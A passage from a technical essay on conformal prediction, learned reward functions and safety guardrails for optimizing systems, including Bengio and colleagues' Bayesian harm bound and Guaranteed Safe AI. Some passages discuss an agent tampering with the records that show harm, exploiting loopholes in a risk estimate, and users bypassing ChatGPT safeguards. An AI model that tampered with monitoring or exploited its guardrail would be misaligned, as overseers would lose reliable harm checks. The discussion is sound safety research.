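Announcing the rule in advance doesn't remove this problem either. In the reweighted method, the new patient also has a weight, and the range is infinite if that weight is more than a fraction α of the total. With 100 candidates, a patient at the very top of the ranking has a ratio of 100, while the ratios of the n calibration patients add up to about n. For a finite range at 95%, 100/(n + 100) must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least about 1,900. For a typical chosen patient, about half as many calibration patients are enough.

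How much wider the ranges become depends on the noise, as it does when protecting small groups. At the level needed for a million candidates, the ranges are less than three times as wide as usual with normal noise, but a million times as wide with Cauchy noise.

With exactly 1,999 calibration patients, a clinic's error rate also depends heavily on which patients it happens to sample. If there are no ties, the ranges miss 0.05% of the population on average, but about 14% of calibration sets give ranges that miss more than 0.1%. Choosing among 100 candidates could raise a 0.1% error rate to nearly 10%. A clinic that wants to be confident in the particular ranges it has computed therefore needs more than the minimum of 1,999 patients.

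### Learned reward functions

Selection can multiply the average error of a learned reward function in the same way. The function predicts how good an action is, and a developer then optimizes a policy to take actions with high predicted reward. Even if the function's average error is low, the optimized policy can have high regret, meaning that it earns much less true reward than the best available policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al.) addresses this problem. A short derivation shows when low average error is enough to ensure low regret.

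Suppose the learned reward has average absolute error ε on actions taken by a reference policy, the known way of acting that generated the data. An action's likelihood ratio is its probability under a new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Prinster and colleagues use the identity that the average loss under the new policy equals the average loss under the reference policy with each case weighted by its likelihood ratio. If the loss is the absolute reward error and the likelihood ratio never exceeds B, the average error under the new policy is at most Bε.

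Suppose the optimizer picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among all policies within that limit. Its choice may not be the best of these policies, because the learned reward may be too low for the best policy's actions, too high for the chosen policy's actions, or both. Underestimates add at most B times their average on the reference policy's actions to the regret, and overestimates add at most B times their average on the same actions. The two averages sum to ε, so regret is at most Bε.

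If the reference policy takes every available action with probability at least p, B is at most 1/p, and an average error far below p ensures low regret. But no fixed average error above zero ensures low regret for every reference policy, because a policy may take some harmful action so rarely that a large error about that action barely affects the average.

Suppose doctors give one patient in 1,000 an unusually high dose. On a scale from 0 to 1, the true reward is 0.6 for the usual dose and 0 for the high one. The learned reward is correct for the usual dose but assigns 1 to the high dose. Its average error is only 0.001, yet a program that maximizes the learned reward gives everyone the high dose, so its regret is 0.6.

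Regularization can reduce this damage by penalizing the new policy for departing from the reference policy. The usual penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio under the new policy. As Beirami and colleagues note, the best policy under this penalty has a known form:

probability of an action ∝ its probability under the reference policy × e^(predicted reward/β).

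In the example, about 5% of patients get the high dose at β = 0.1 and 75% at β = 0.05. If predicted rewards lie between 0 and 1, this formula limits the likelihood ratio to e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The average reward error therefore can't grow by more than that factor, but this limit is of little use unless the original error was tiny. *ExpBoN* gives a limit of the same form for best-of-n when random noise is added to the scores, with the scale of the noise in place of β.

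A small KL divergence alone doesn't limit the likelihood ratio. Suppose a policy puts 1% of its probability on an action that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, and otherwise follows the reference policy. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08, but its likelihood ratio for that action is 10,000. For comparison, Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier work had treated as the exact value. This bound is about 3.6 for n = 100.

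## The view that guarantees must rest on assumptions about the world

A guarantee that must hold for every population becomes harder to meet as the search gets longer, and if it must also hold for every selection rule, only trivial prediction sets can meet it. One response is to allow assumptions. In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) conclude from the impossibility theorems that a useful method with conditional coverage must either assume some structure in the population or guarantee coverage only in the limit of infinite data.

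Few doctors believe that the strange populations in the impossibility proof exist, yet a distribution-free guarantee has to hold for them too. A true assumption that rules them out can give a separate bound at each input. The bound then applies to whatever input the program picks, however long it searches, provided its search rule ignores the calibration data.

### Assuming that similar patients have similar errors

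Suppose the clinic knows that, for any width, the probability that the model's error exceeds that width changes by at most one percentage point per year of age. To make a range for a 30-year-old, the clinic computes q̂ from calibration patients within three years of that age. Coverage is then at least 95% on average across patients aged 27 to 33. At exactly 30 it can be at most three points lower, so it is at least 92%. This bound holds however many patients the program compared.

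A clinic would rarely know the figure of one point per year. Zhao and colleagues analyse a method that doesn't ask for it, called localized calibration. It gives each calibration record a weight that depends on how close the record is to the new case, takes q̂ from the weighted errors, and narrows the window of "close" records as more data arrive. The analysis still assumes that some finite constant λ exists for which

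|F(t | x) − F(t | x′)| ≤ λ‖x − x′‖ˢ for every t and all inputs x, x′ near the case,

where F(t | x) is the probability that the score at input x is at most t. It also assumes independent records, a reasonable density of them around the case, and scores that are not too sparse near the quantile. With n records, d measurements per patient and a window of width h, the error in coverage is then of order

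hˢ + √(log n / (n hᵈ)).

The left-hand term comes from averaging over patients who differ from the one in question, and it grows as the window widens. The right-hand term is chance variation, which grows as the window narrows because fewer records fall inside it. Choosing the width that best balances the two terms gives an error of order (log n / n)^(s/(2s+d)).

The table sets s = 1, the most favourable value this condition allows unless the errors near the case don't vary. It leaves out the unknown constants, so the figures show orders of magnitude, not bounds. The number of records in the window rests on the assumptions that each measurement runs from 0 to 1 and that patients are spread evenly.

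| Measurements (d) | Coverage error with a million records | Records in the window | Records needed for the same error as d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 24,000 | 48,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 3,700 | 1 million |
| 5 | 0.20 | 340 | 7 billion |
| 10 | 0.39 | 89 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 20 | 0.60 | 38 | 3.5 × 10²⁸ |

With two measurements, a 95% guarantee might mean 89% coverage for the patient in question. With twenty, the guarantee is almost meaningless for that patient, because the best window spans 60% of the range of every measurement and the "similar" patients inside it may have little in common. Zhao and colleagues keep marginal coverage as their main guarantee, partly because it works for contexts that have many dimensions or no clear structure.

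Their rate also holds only for one fixed case in the interior of the data, not uniformly over all cases. A program that looks for the highest forecast may well choose a case at the edge, where patients are unusual. If records are 100 times sparser around that case, the chance variation for a given window is ten times as large.

Other work applies the same idea to decisions. A shop that doesn't know next week's demand can compute the worst loss over the prediction set for each possible order, then place the order whose worst loss is smallest. If the set has 95% coverage, the actual loss is no larger than that worst loss at least 95% of the time. The shop can search every possible order without weakening this guarantee, because its order doesn't change demand. A dose does change a patient's blood pressure, so the clinic can't use this argument unchanged. The shop's guarantee is also only an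 average over weeks. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Model Selection for Conformalized Robust Optimization*, strengthen it to hold for the particular context at hand, using a method that picks a separate prediction model for each case. They prove the stronger guarantee only in the limit of large samples and under nonparametric assumptions, whereas one of their methods achieves the average guarantee with any number of records.

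### Choosing by the lower confidence bound

An optimizer that picks actions also has to weigh a well-tested dose against a promising one that few patients have taken. A pessimistic optimizer subtracts an error bar from each action's estimated value to get a lower confidence bound, then picks the action with the highest bound.

Suppose individual results vary with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. On dose A, 400 patients had an average fall of 12 mmHg, with a standard error of 0.5. On dose B, four patients had an average fall of 18 mmHg, with a standard error of 5. Ranking by averages favours B. Error bars of 2.24 standard errors hold for both doses at once with 95% probability. The lower bounds are then 10.9 for A and 6.8 for B, so the pessimistic program picks A.

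*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) studies this rule in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from existing records and can't run experiments. Jin, Yang and Wang show that ranking actions by their averages can favour one only because its average in a small sample was high by chance, as in the optimizer's curse.

The proof that pessimism helps is short when there is a single decision. Let μ(a) be the true average result of action a, μ̂(a) its estimate and Γ(a) its error bar. Call the chosen action â and the best one a*. If the error bars are valid, then

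μ(â) ≥ μ̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ μ̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

The outer steps use the error bars at â and a*, and the middle step holds because â has the highest lower bound. So the chosen action is worth at least its lower bound, and it falls short of the best action by at most 2Γ(a*). If A is the better dose, the clinic loses at most 2.2 mmHg, however many badly tested alternatives were on the list. If B is better, the clinic could lose up to 22 mmHg, because the records contain so little information about B.

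Nobody knows in advance which action will be â, so the error bars have to be valid for all actions at once. Suppose 100 doses are equally good, their estimates have independent normal errors, and each has its own 95% error bar. Each lower bound is too high only 2.5% of the time. But the program picks the dose with the highest lower bound, and that bound is too high whenever any of the 100 is, which happens 92% of the time. To be valid together, the bars must extend 3.48 standard errors instead of 1.96, or 5.45 for a million doses.

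For a short list of doses, each with plenty of patients, a guarantee needs few assumptions beyond independent results with normal or bounded noise. It needs much more when patient profiles never repeat or doses vary continuously. The clinic then has no finite list to divide the permitted error across, and distribution-free intervals for averages stay wide however much data it collects.

Jin and colleagues fill the gap with a linear model. They assume that the expected reward, and the probabilities of what happens next, are linear functions of d known features φ(x, a) of the situation x and the action a. The error bar is

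Γ(x, a) = β√(φ(x, a)ᵀ A⁻¹ φ(x, a)),

where the matrix A is the sum of φφᵀ over the records, plus the identity matrix, and β is a multiplier that grows with d and with the number of steps in the task. The bar is narrow for an action whose features resemble combinations that occur often in the records, even if nobody has taken that exact action. Since the model has finitely many unknown coefficients, a bound on their joint error gives bars for every situation and action at once. For tasks with several steps, the program works backwards from the last step and subtracts a bar at each. Its shortfall is at most twice the sum of the bars along the best policy's path. In linear problems, no method can improve on this by more than factors that depend on d and the number of steps.

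If the records cover the best policy's path well, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records, so four times as many records halve it. If we assume only smoothness, halving the error with twenty measurements takes about four million times as many records. The linear model needs far fewer because it assumes far more. Jin and colleagues call their guarantee "assumption-free", in their own quotation marks, because the records need not cover every action. The guarantee is not distribution-free, since the linear model must be right.

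### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes basing guarantees for AI systems in general on an explicit model of the world. This world model describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, which anyone can check, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

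In the clinic, the world model might be a set of equations for how the drug spreads through the body and lowers blood pressure. The specification might allow a dangerous fall in at most one patient in 10,000. The verifier would then have to show that this limit holds for every dose the program can choose. If it did, even a longer search couldn't find a dose that exceeds the limit within the model.

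Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give comparable assurance. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also assume that later inputs will resemble the test inputs, whereas a powerful AI system is likely to create new situations through its actions. The paper uses bridge building as a comparison. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that a sound model can help a great deal, although better materials presumably helped too. The comparison is limited, however, because bridge traffic isn't chosen by an optimizer searching for loads that engineers have miscalculated.

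The proposal demands a lot of the world model, which should include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, the model should also be cautious. A cautious model can be wrong about many things without invalidating the proof, as long as it never makes a harmful action look safe. If the designers are unsure which model is right, the proposal lets them use several, or a probability distribution over them.

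### A bound on harm from competing theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out what such a distribution can guarantee. It considers a set of different theories of the world, one of which is correct. A majority vote among the theories on whether an action is harmful could go wrong, because the correct theory may be in the minority. But the highest probability of harm that any theory gives can't be below the true one. A large set will nearly always include a theory that predicts disaster, so the method has to discard theories that the data have made implausible without discarding the correct one.

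Bayes' rule weights each theory by its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability times the probability the theory gave to the observed data. When the true theory generates the data, one divided by its posterior does not increase on average. A positive quantity with this property has probability at most ξ of ever reaching 1/ξ times its starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below ξ times its prior.

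A guardrail, meaning a program that blocks risky actions, can use this fact as follows.

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction γ of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it.
3. Block an action if any theory on the shortlist puts its probability of harm above a chosen limit.

If γ is less than ξ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory stays on the shortlist at all times with probability at least 1 − ξ. The highest probability of harm on the shortlist is then at least the true one, for every action and at every moment simultaneously. An optimizer can therefore propose whatever action it likes. The data need not be independent either, which matters because an agent's own actions change what it observes. (With independent data, a simpler rule eventually works: pick the theory with the highest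 product of posterior and predicted harm, and use its prediction. The theorem doesn't say how much data "eventually" requires.)

This is consistent with the impossibility theorems because the guarantee requires the true theory to have a prior above zero. A prior can give positive weight to at most countably many theories, but there are uncountably many possible distributions, so every prior leaves most of them out. Even when the true theory has positive weight, the guarantee may require a very small γ. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and ξ is 0.05, γ must be below one in 20 million, and an action can then be ruled out because of a theory with a tiny posterior.

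Bengio and colleagues tested the trade-off in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards for up to 25 rounds. The game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold, so the most attractive actions tended to be the most dangerous. The prior gave equal weight to 1,024 possible reward vectors. The guardrail rejected almost every action when γ was near zero, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When γ was near one, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that averaged the predicted harm over all theories.

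The accuracy of the harm estimates is directly relevant to selection. When γ was large, the guardrail's estimate for randomly chosen actions was at least as high as the true probability of harm far more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low. Most of the overestimates were for safer actions, so the good average record hid the errors on the actions that mattered most.

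### Whether the records can support the assumption

The main objection to all of these methods is that nobody can confirm their assumptions from the records alone. Suppose an assumption fails for one patient in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 records will contain no such patient at least 99% of the time, but a program that searches a million candidates will almost certainly encounter one. If the model overestimates the drug's benefit for such patients, the program is likely to pick one.

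Pessimism offers no protection if the error bars come from the wrong model. Suppose the clinic assumes that the fall in blood pressure is proportional to the dose, and has 10,000 records with doses spread evenly between 0 and 1 unit. The fitted slope is 12 mmHg per unit, and individual results again vary with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. If the straight line is right, 95% error bars that hold at all doses at once extend only about 0.3 mmHg either side of the estimate at one unit and 1 mmHg at three units. The lower bounds are then 11.7 and 35 mmHg, so the pessimistic program chooses three units, triple the highest dose anyone has tried. More records at the old doses would narrow the bars further, but the clinic could not learn from them whether the effect stays proportional at higher doses.

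The Bayesian bound has the same weakness if the true theory is not among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the posterior then settles on the available theories with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. This divergence is an average over the data, so errors about rare actions add little to it. Suppose one patient in a million receives a dose that harms half of those who take it, and a theory puts the risk at 0.1%. That error adds less than three millionths to the divergence. If the true theory were a candidate, the guardrail would probably keep it and block the dose, but without it, the guardrail may rely on a theory that is accurate on average and allow the dose.

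Sometimes no amount of ordinary data can distinguish between competing theories. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when the records show harm. The two make identical predictions until the recording system fails, and an agent might cause that failure itself. The paper proposes making γ small enough to keep both theories on the shortlist. If the theory of actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering. This works without anyone knowing which theory is true, but someone must have included both among the candidates.

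Defenders of structural assumptions can fairly reply that guarantees of average coverage also rest on an assumption, and that an optimizer is known to break it by choosing its own inputs. Engineers can at least check an explicit assumption against other evidence. Some guarantees also weaken only gradually when their assumptions are wrong. For example, if the clinic's errors change by two points per year of age instead of one, coverage at age 30 is still at least 89%.

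How convincing this view is depends on where the assumption comes from. A pharmacologist may have good reasons, independent of the clinic's records, to believe that blood pressure responds smoothly to dose up to a known toxic level. Nobody has comparable knowledge about everything an autonomous AI system might do. The table for localized calibration also shows that a believable assumption may be too weak to help when there are many measurements.

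Bengio and colleagues expect that a practical guardrail would use a neural network to approximate the posteriors, since calculating them exactly is too slow. The harm bound doesn't cover the network's errors, and one of the open problems they list is how to make sure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. So even if the world model is right, the guardrail depends on the network being accurate for the actions that a search proposes.

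## The view that coverage should be promised for the decisions actually made

If a clinic can't justify assuming a smooth or linear model, it might settle for a guarantee that covers only the decisions it makes, which are whom to call in and how to treat them. On this view, the guarantee should still be distribution-free, but the 95% coverage should be an average over those decisions, not over everyone who might have come in.

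### When one prediction set covers every action

Sometimes ordinary marginal coverage is already enough. Suppose patients arrive at random, each with an unknown illness Y, and the doctor chooses a treatment a after seeing the patient's recorded details X. The treatment affects how well things turn out, but not which illness the patient arrived with. Let u(a, y) be the utility of treatment a for illness y. Each treatment then has a floor, its worst utility over the prediction set:

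m(a, X) = the smallest u(a, y) over all y in C(X).

If the set contains the true illness, u(a, Y) can't be below m(a, X), because Y is one of the illnesses that the minimum runs over. This is true of every treatment at once, so

P(u(a, Y) ≥ m(a, X) for every a) ≥ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The doctor can compare a million treatments by any method, and the floor of the chosen one still holds at least 95% of the time. All the treatments share a single unknown, the illness, so the floors can fail only if the prediction set doesn't contain the illness. By contrast, when a pessimistic program compared 100 doses, it needed wider error bars than for one dose, because each dose's estimate had its own error.

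*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) gives this proof for the treatment with the highest floor. Choosing that treatment is the max-min rule. The treatment's floor serves as a utility certificate, meaning that the actual utility should reach it with probability at least 1 − α. Suppose the utilities are as follows.

| Treatment | Healthy | Pneumonia | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
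| Send home | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotics | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Isolation ward | 4 | 5 | 8 |

If the prediction set is {healthy, pneumonia}, the floors are 0, 7 and 4, so the doctor prescribes antibiotics and can certify 7. If the set contains all three conditions, the floors are 0, 3 and 4, so the doctor chooses the isolation ward and can certify only 4.

The rule may look crude, since it ignores which illnesses in the set are more likely. But Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that it is the best possible for one natural goal, as Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, recount. The goal is to choose a policy a(x) and a certificate ν(x) with the highest average certificate, subject to

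P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Acting by the max-min rule on a suitably designed prediction set achieves the optimum. Given any policy and certificate ν(x) that meet the constraint, let C(x) be the set of illnesses for which the policy's treatment reaches ν(x). The constraint ensures that this set has marginal coverage of at least 1 − α. The policy's treatment has a worst case of at least ν(x) over C(x), and the max-min rule picks the treatment with the best worst case, so its certificate is at least as high. The doctor can therefore do as well with prediction sets as with full probabilities.

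The best sets for this purpose cover some patients better than others. Only the average coverage is constrained, so these sets place the permitted errors where errors raise the certificate most.

The max-min rule also takes no account of what happens when the set is wrong. Suppose treatment A costs at most 2 for any illness in the set but 200 for some illness outside it, while treatment B costs at most 5 inside and 10 outside. The max-min rule picks A. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, study a decision-maker who cares about expected loss. They show that if the set covers the outcome with probability at least 1 − α, the worst possible expected loss of an action is

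worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. At α = 0.05 this gives 11.9 for A and 5.25 for B, so B is the safer choice. The derivation assumes coverage at each individual input, which useful distribution-free sets can't guarantee. With marginal coverage, Wang and Dobriban rely on experiments, in which their rule made fewer critical mistakes than the max-min rule, especially when errors outside the set were costly.

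### Where the free guarantee stops

The proof used marginal coverage for the patient in front of the doctor, so that patient must arrive in the same way as the calibration patients. Simeone explicitly assumes that the agent cannot modify the environment, meaning the joint distribution of the hidden state and what the agent observes. A program that searches the register for the patient with the highest certificate changes that distribution. The illness still doesn't depend on the treatment, but the program may tend to pick the patients whose sets are wrong.

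The proof also assumed that all the actions share one outcome. A dose of a blood-pressure drug changes the patient's blood pressure, so each dose has its own outcome and needs its own prediction set. Suppose there are 20 doses, each dose's set is wrong for 5% of patients, and no two sets are wrong for the same patient. Every patient then has exactly one dose whose set is wrong. If the wrong set always makes its dose look best, the program picks that dose every time. Coverage for the chosen dose is zero, even though each dose's set has 95% coverage.

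Even if patients arrive at random and treatments leave the illness unchanged, the guarantee averages over all treatments. If a doctor recommends surgery to 4% of patients, the certificate could be false for every one of them and coverage could still meet the 95% target overall. Zhu and colleagues call such an average dangerously misleading, because it can hide the failures of a risky decision among safe ones.

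### Coverage for the cases a rule selects

If the trouble is that a program chooses the patient, the clinic can aim for selection-conditional coverage, which means coverage among the cases that a stated selection rule picks out:

P(Yⱼ ∈ Cⱼ | the rule selects patient j) ≥ 1 − α.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, developed a general method for guaranteeing coverage for the decisions actually made. They cite an analysis of drug-discovery data in which ordinary prediction sets had a permitted miscoverage rate of 1%. Among compounds that looked promising because their set contained only the label "active", more than 30% of the sets were wrong. Marginal coverage allows this as long as such sets make up no more than about one in 30 of all sets.

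To remedy this, they calibrate the prediction for a selected patient j only on patients whom the rule would have selected in j's position.

1. Take a calibration patient i and swap the two, so that i joins the register in j's place and j joins the calibration data.
2. Run the selection rule again on the swapped data.
3. If the rule now selects i, add i to the reference set.
4. Repeat for every calibration patient, then compute q̂ from the errors in the reference set alone.

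If the rule uses calibration outcomes, the swap requires patient j's outcome, which nobody knows yet. The clinic therefore repeats the procedure for each candidate outcome y and keeps the candidates that fit. If the rule uses only inputs, one pass is enough.

The proof uses the rank argument again. We consider patient j together with the n calibration patients, without knowing who is in which position. Before selection, each of these n + 1 people is equally likely to be the one on the register. Once we know that the rule selected the person on the register, we can exclude anyone it would have passed over. This leaves the reference set and patient j, each still equally likely to be the person on the register. So patient j's error is equally likely to have any rank among the errors in this group. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most the average of 1/(r + 1), where r is the size of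 the reference set.

The rule can be as complicated as the clinic likes. For example, it can choose the group of patients with the highest total forecast that fits within a budget, or select patients based on an initial round of prediction sets. It can also use the calibration data, as long as the order of the calibration patients makes no difference. Earlier guarantees covered only selection rules that didn't use that data. The clinic must be able to rerun the rule, but doesn't need to understand it. If the rule uses only inputs, this takes at most one run for each pair of a calibration patient and a selected patient.

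When the rule picks the K highest forecasts, no reruns are needed. Jin and Ren prove that the reference set consists of the calibration patients whose forecasts exceed the (K + 1)-th highest on the register. If the register has m people from the same population, a share (K + 1)/(m + 1) of the calibration patients qualifies on average. A finite range at 95% requires 19 qualifying patients. A clinic that calls in the top 100 of 10,000 people therefore needs about 1,900 calibration patients, but one that calls in only the top person needs about 95,000. The simple method of dividing α by the number of candidates needed almost 200,000, so knowing the rule cuts the number by about half, but the clinic still needs data on patients as unusual as the one it selects.

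In experiments on drug discovery and health-risk prediction, Jin and Ren found that ordinary prediction sets could cover selected cases too rarely or too often, while theirs met the target. Their ranges were shorter where the ordinary ones had been too cautious. One test used an HIV screening dataset of 41,127 compounds. After training a small neural network on a fifth of them, they split the rest at random into calibration and test data, so exchangeability held by design.

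Statisticians often control the false coverage rate instead, which is the expected share of selected patients whose sets are wrong, counted as zero when the rule selects nobody. Jin and Ren show that selection-conditional coverage, as defined above, doesn't always keep this rate below α. A stricter version that also requires coverage for each possible number of selected patients does. A low false coverage rate doesn't ensure selection-conditional coverage either. If the clinic considers one patient at a time, any sets with marginal coverage keep the rate below α. The program could select one patient in 25 and give a wrong range every time, and the false coverage rate would be only 4%.

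Selection-conditional coverage still depends on choosing from a pool that resembles the calibration data. The method works by swapping calibration points with candidates from that pool, so it can't be used when a program designs a new compound instead of picking one from a library.

### Coverage for each action

A patient who is told to have surgery wants to know how reliable recommendations for surgery are. Action-conditional coverage promises at least 1 − α among the cases in which a given action is taken, for every action separately:

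P(Y ∈ C(X) | the max-min rule picks a) ≥ 1 − α for each action a.

By the same argument as before, the certificate then holds with at least that probability among the patients who get each treatment.

If doctors assigned treatments by a fixed rule based on X, the clinic could compute a separate q̂ for each treatment. The max-min rule is harder because the treatment depends on the prediction set. When the clinic widens the sets of patients who are due for surgery, some of their floors drop and the rule assigns those patients a different treatment. This changes the surgery group, so the widths computed for the original group may now be wrong.

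Zhu and colleagues handle this loop with an algorithm called AC-RAC. It starts from any model that gives each patient a probability for each illness, and assigns each treatment a reward λₐ ≥ 0 for extra coverage.

1. For given rewards, choose a coverage level t for each patient. Raising t lowers the utility that the model can guarantee but adds λₐ × (t − (1 − α)), where a is the treatment with the highest guaranteed utility at level t. The algorithm picks the t with the highest total.
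2. This level determines a treatment and a prediction set. The set contains every illness for which that treatment gives at least the guaranteed utility.
3. For each calibration patient and treatment, find the smallest reward at which the set would include the patient's true illness. This is the patient's score for that treatment.
4. Add the new patient to the calibration data with a guessed illness y. Fit the rewards to all n + 1 patients by minimizing the pinball loss, which is smallest at a chosen quantile just as squared error is smallest at the mean.
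5. Keep y in the final set if the fitted rewards would include it, and repeat for every possible illness.

Including the new patient in the fit treats all n + 1 patients alike, which is what the rank argument needs. Zhu and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α for every action if the data are exchangeable. The theorem assumes that step 4 finds the exact minimum, which the implementation searches for with small downhill steps. For independent data with continuous scores, coverage for action a is also at most

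1 − α + (number of actions)/((n + 1) × P(action a)).

Suppose there are four treatments, one of which goes to 2.7% of patients. With 10,000 calibration patients, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points, so coverage for that treatment is close to the target. With 1,000, the term is about 15 points and the upper bound exceeds 100%. The lower bound still holds, but the sets for the rare treatment may be much wider than necessary.

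Zhu and colleagues tested the algorithm on chest X-rays with four labels (normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity) and four possible actions, at α = 0.05. Averaged over 40 random seeds, AC-RAC was the only method to meet the target for every action it took. The other conformal methods, including Kiyani and colleagues' method for marginal coverage, missed too often for some actions and too rarely for others. They also never chose quarantine, whereas AC-RAC chose it for 2.72% of patients. AC-RAC's average certificate was slightly lower than the marginal method's, but it made markedly fewer critical errors, such as a high-risk action for a vulnerable patient.

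The average AC-RAC set contained 3.37 of the four labels, compared with 3.25 for the marginal method. Both averages are close to the 3.8 of a trivial method that lists all four labels 95% of the time and none otherwise. Size is a poor measure of how informative these sets are, because by construction the set includes every label for which the chosen action is good enough. It can be large simply because the action suits most conditions.

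The other experiment concerned recommending movies that users would rate from 1 to 5. The utility of recommending a movie was its rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it was 0. The max-min rule therefore recommends a movie only if every rating in the set is above 3, leaving ties aside. A marginal guarantee can hold mostly because of the movies that the system doesn't recommend, for which the certificate of 0 is always right. Again only AC-RAC met the target for each action. Its certificate was about as high as the marginal method's, and it made far fewer critical errors.

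With the stronger guarantee, the set-based method may no longer be optimal. Under marginal coverage, optimizing over prediction sets reaches the same best value as optimizing over policies directly. Under action-conditional coverage, Zhu and colleagues show only that the best sets give a policy that meets the constraint, so a better policy may exist. For example, a specialized treatment might be excellent for a few easy cases and poor for everyone else. Direct optimization could reserve the treatment for those cases, but the set-based method must certify it for whatever group the max-min rule assigns to it, including patients near the boundary.

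The theorem covers only finite lists of actions. A clinic can round a continuous dose to one of, say, 1,000 values and keep the guarantee for those values. But if all 1,000 are equally common, the last term of the upper bound is a million divided by n + 1, so the clinic needs about 100 million calibration patients to reduce it to one percentage point. Zhu and colleagues suggest learning λ as a function of the action, which would let similar doses share data, but they note that this needs new proofs. Even new proofs would not help if every patient profile leads to a different action, because conditioning on the action is then the same as conditioning on the profile. Action-conditional coverage becomes conditional coverage, which only trivial sets can guarantee when profiles never repeat. A language model that writes a different answer to every question is close to this case.

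### When the action changes the outcome

Zhu and colleagues assume that the illness, or the movie rating, is the same whatever the system does. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, drop this assumption. Each action a in a finite list has its own potential outcome Y(a), the result that would follow from that action, and its own prediction set C(x, a). The max-min rule now picks the action whose worst utility over its own set is highest.

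One could ask for three different kinds of coverage here.

| Coverage | What it requires | Is it enough for the chosen action? |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action marginal | Each action's set has 95% coverage if everyone takes that action | No |
| Universal | The chosen action's set has 95% coverage under every policy | Yes |
| Policy-coupled | The chosen action's set has 95% coverage under the max-min policy that the sets themselves produce | Yes, for that policy |

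Most earlier work on prediction sets for treatment effects aimed for per-action coverage. The example with 20 doses shows why this isn't enough. Zheng and Jin argue that policy-coupled coverage is the right target and prove that the max-min rule has the best worst-case performance over all populations in which the sets have this coverage.

They also prove that demanding universal coverage, a strictly stronger property, doesn't lower the best achievable certificate. Given sets with policy-coupled coverage, the clinic can keep each patient's set for the dose that the max-min rule chooses and replace the sets for all other doses with the whole range of outcomes. The floors for those other doses can only fall, so the rule makes the same choice with the same certificate. Under any other policy, the set for the chosen dose now misses the outcome only when the policy agrees with the max-min rule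 and that rule's set misses, which has probability at most α. The clinic can therefore have a guarantee for every policy without lowering the certificate, because its sets for the rejected doses are uninformative.

The data are a bigger problem than the definition. A calibration record contains the outcome only for the dose the patient received. If doctors assigned 20 doses at random with equal probability, only about one record in 20 shows the outcome of the dose the program would have chosen. A clinic that used only matching records would need about 380 records to get the 19 that a finite range requires. If the probabilities were unequal but known, the clinic would also have to weight the matching records. But if doctors gave high doses to patients who looked robust in ways nobody recorded, weighting based on the records can't correct for that.

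Zheng and Jin propose a weighted two-stage procedure that achieves policy-coupled coverage in finite samples. In simulations and on data from a real email-marketing experiment, it gave higher utility than existing approaches while keeping its coverage. Methods that treated the outcome as independent of the action had lower utility and worse coverage. Policy-coupled coverage is still an average over all patients and the actions they receive, so coverage could fall short for an action that the policy rarely takes.

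### Promising coverage for a whole family of rules

The guarantees so far apply to one rule or one policy. A clinic that doesn't know which rule the program will use could try to cover all the likely ones at once. Suppose each rule picks its patients at random from a group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. Covering every rule then means covering every group in a family of such groups. Barber and colleagues give a method for this.

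1. List the groups in the family that contain at least about a fraction δ of the calibration patients.
2. For each group, compute q̂ from the errors of its own calibration patients, at a coverage level slightly above 1 − α.
3. Give a new patient the largest q̂ of any group that includes them.

If q̂ is 7 mmHg for all patients, 8 for the under-40s and 11 for smokers, a 30-year-old smoker gets a range of 11 mmHg on either side of the forecast. The guarantee holds for any family of groups, but the ranges widen as the family grows, because a patient who belongs to more groups is more likely to belong to one with large errors. If the family includes every group of at least a tenth of patients, any patient can be grouped with those who have the largest errors. With α = 0.05, everyone's range then reaches roughly the 99.5th percentile of all errors, the same level as the trivial method, which runs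 at miscoverage αδ.

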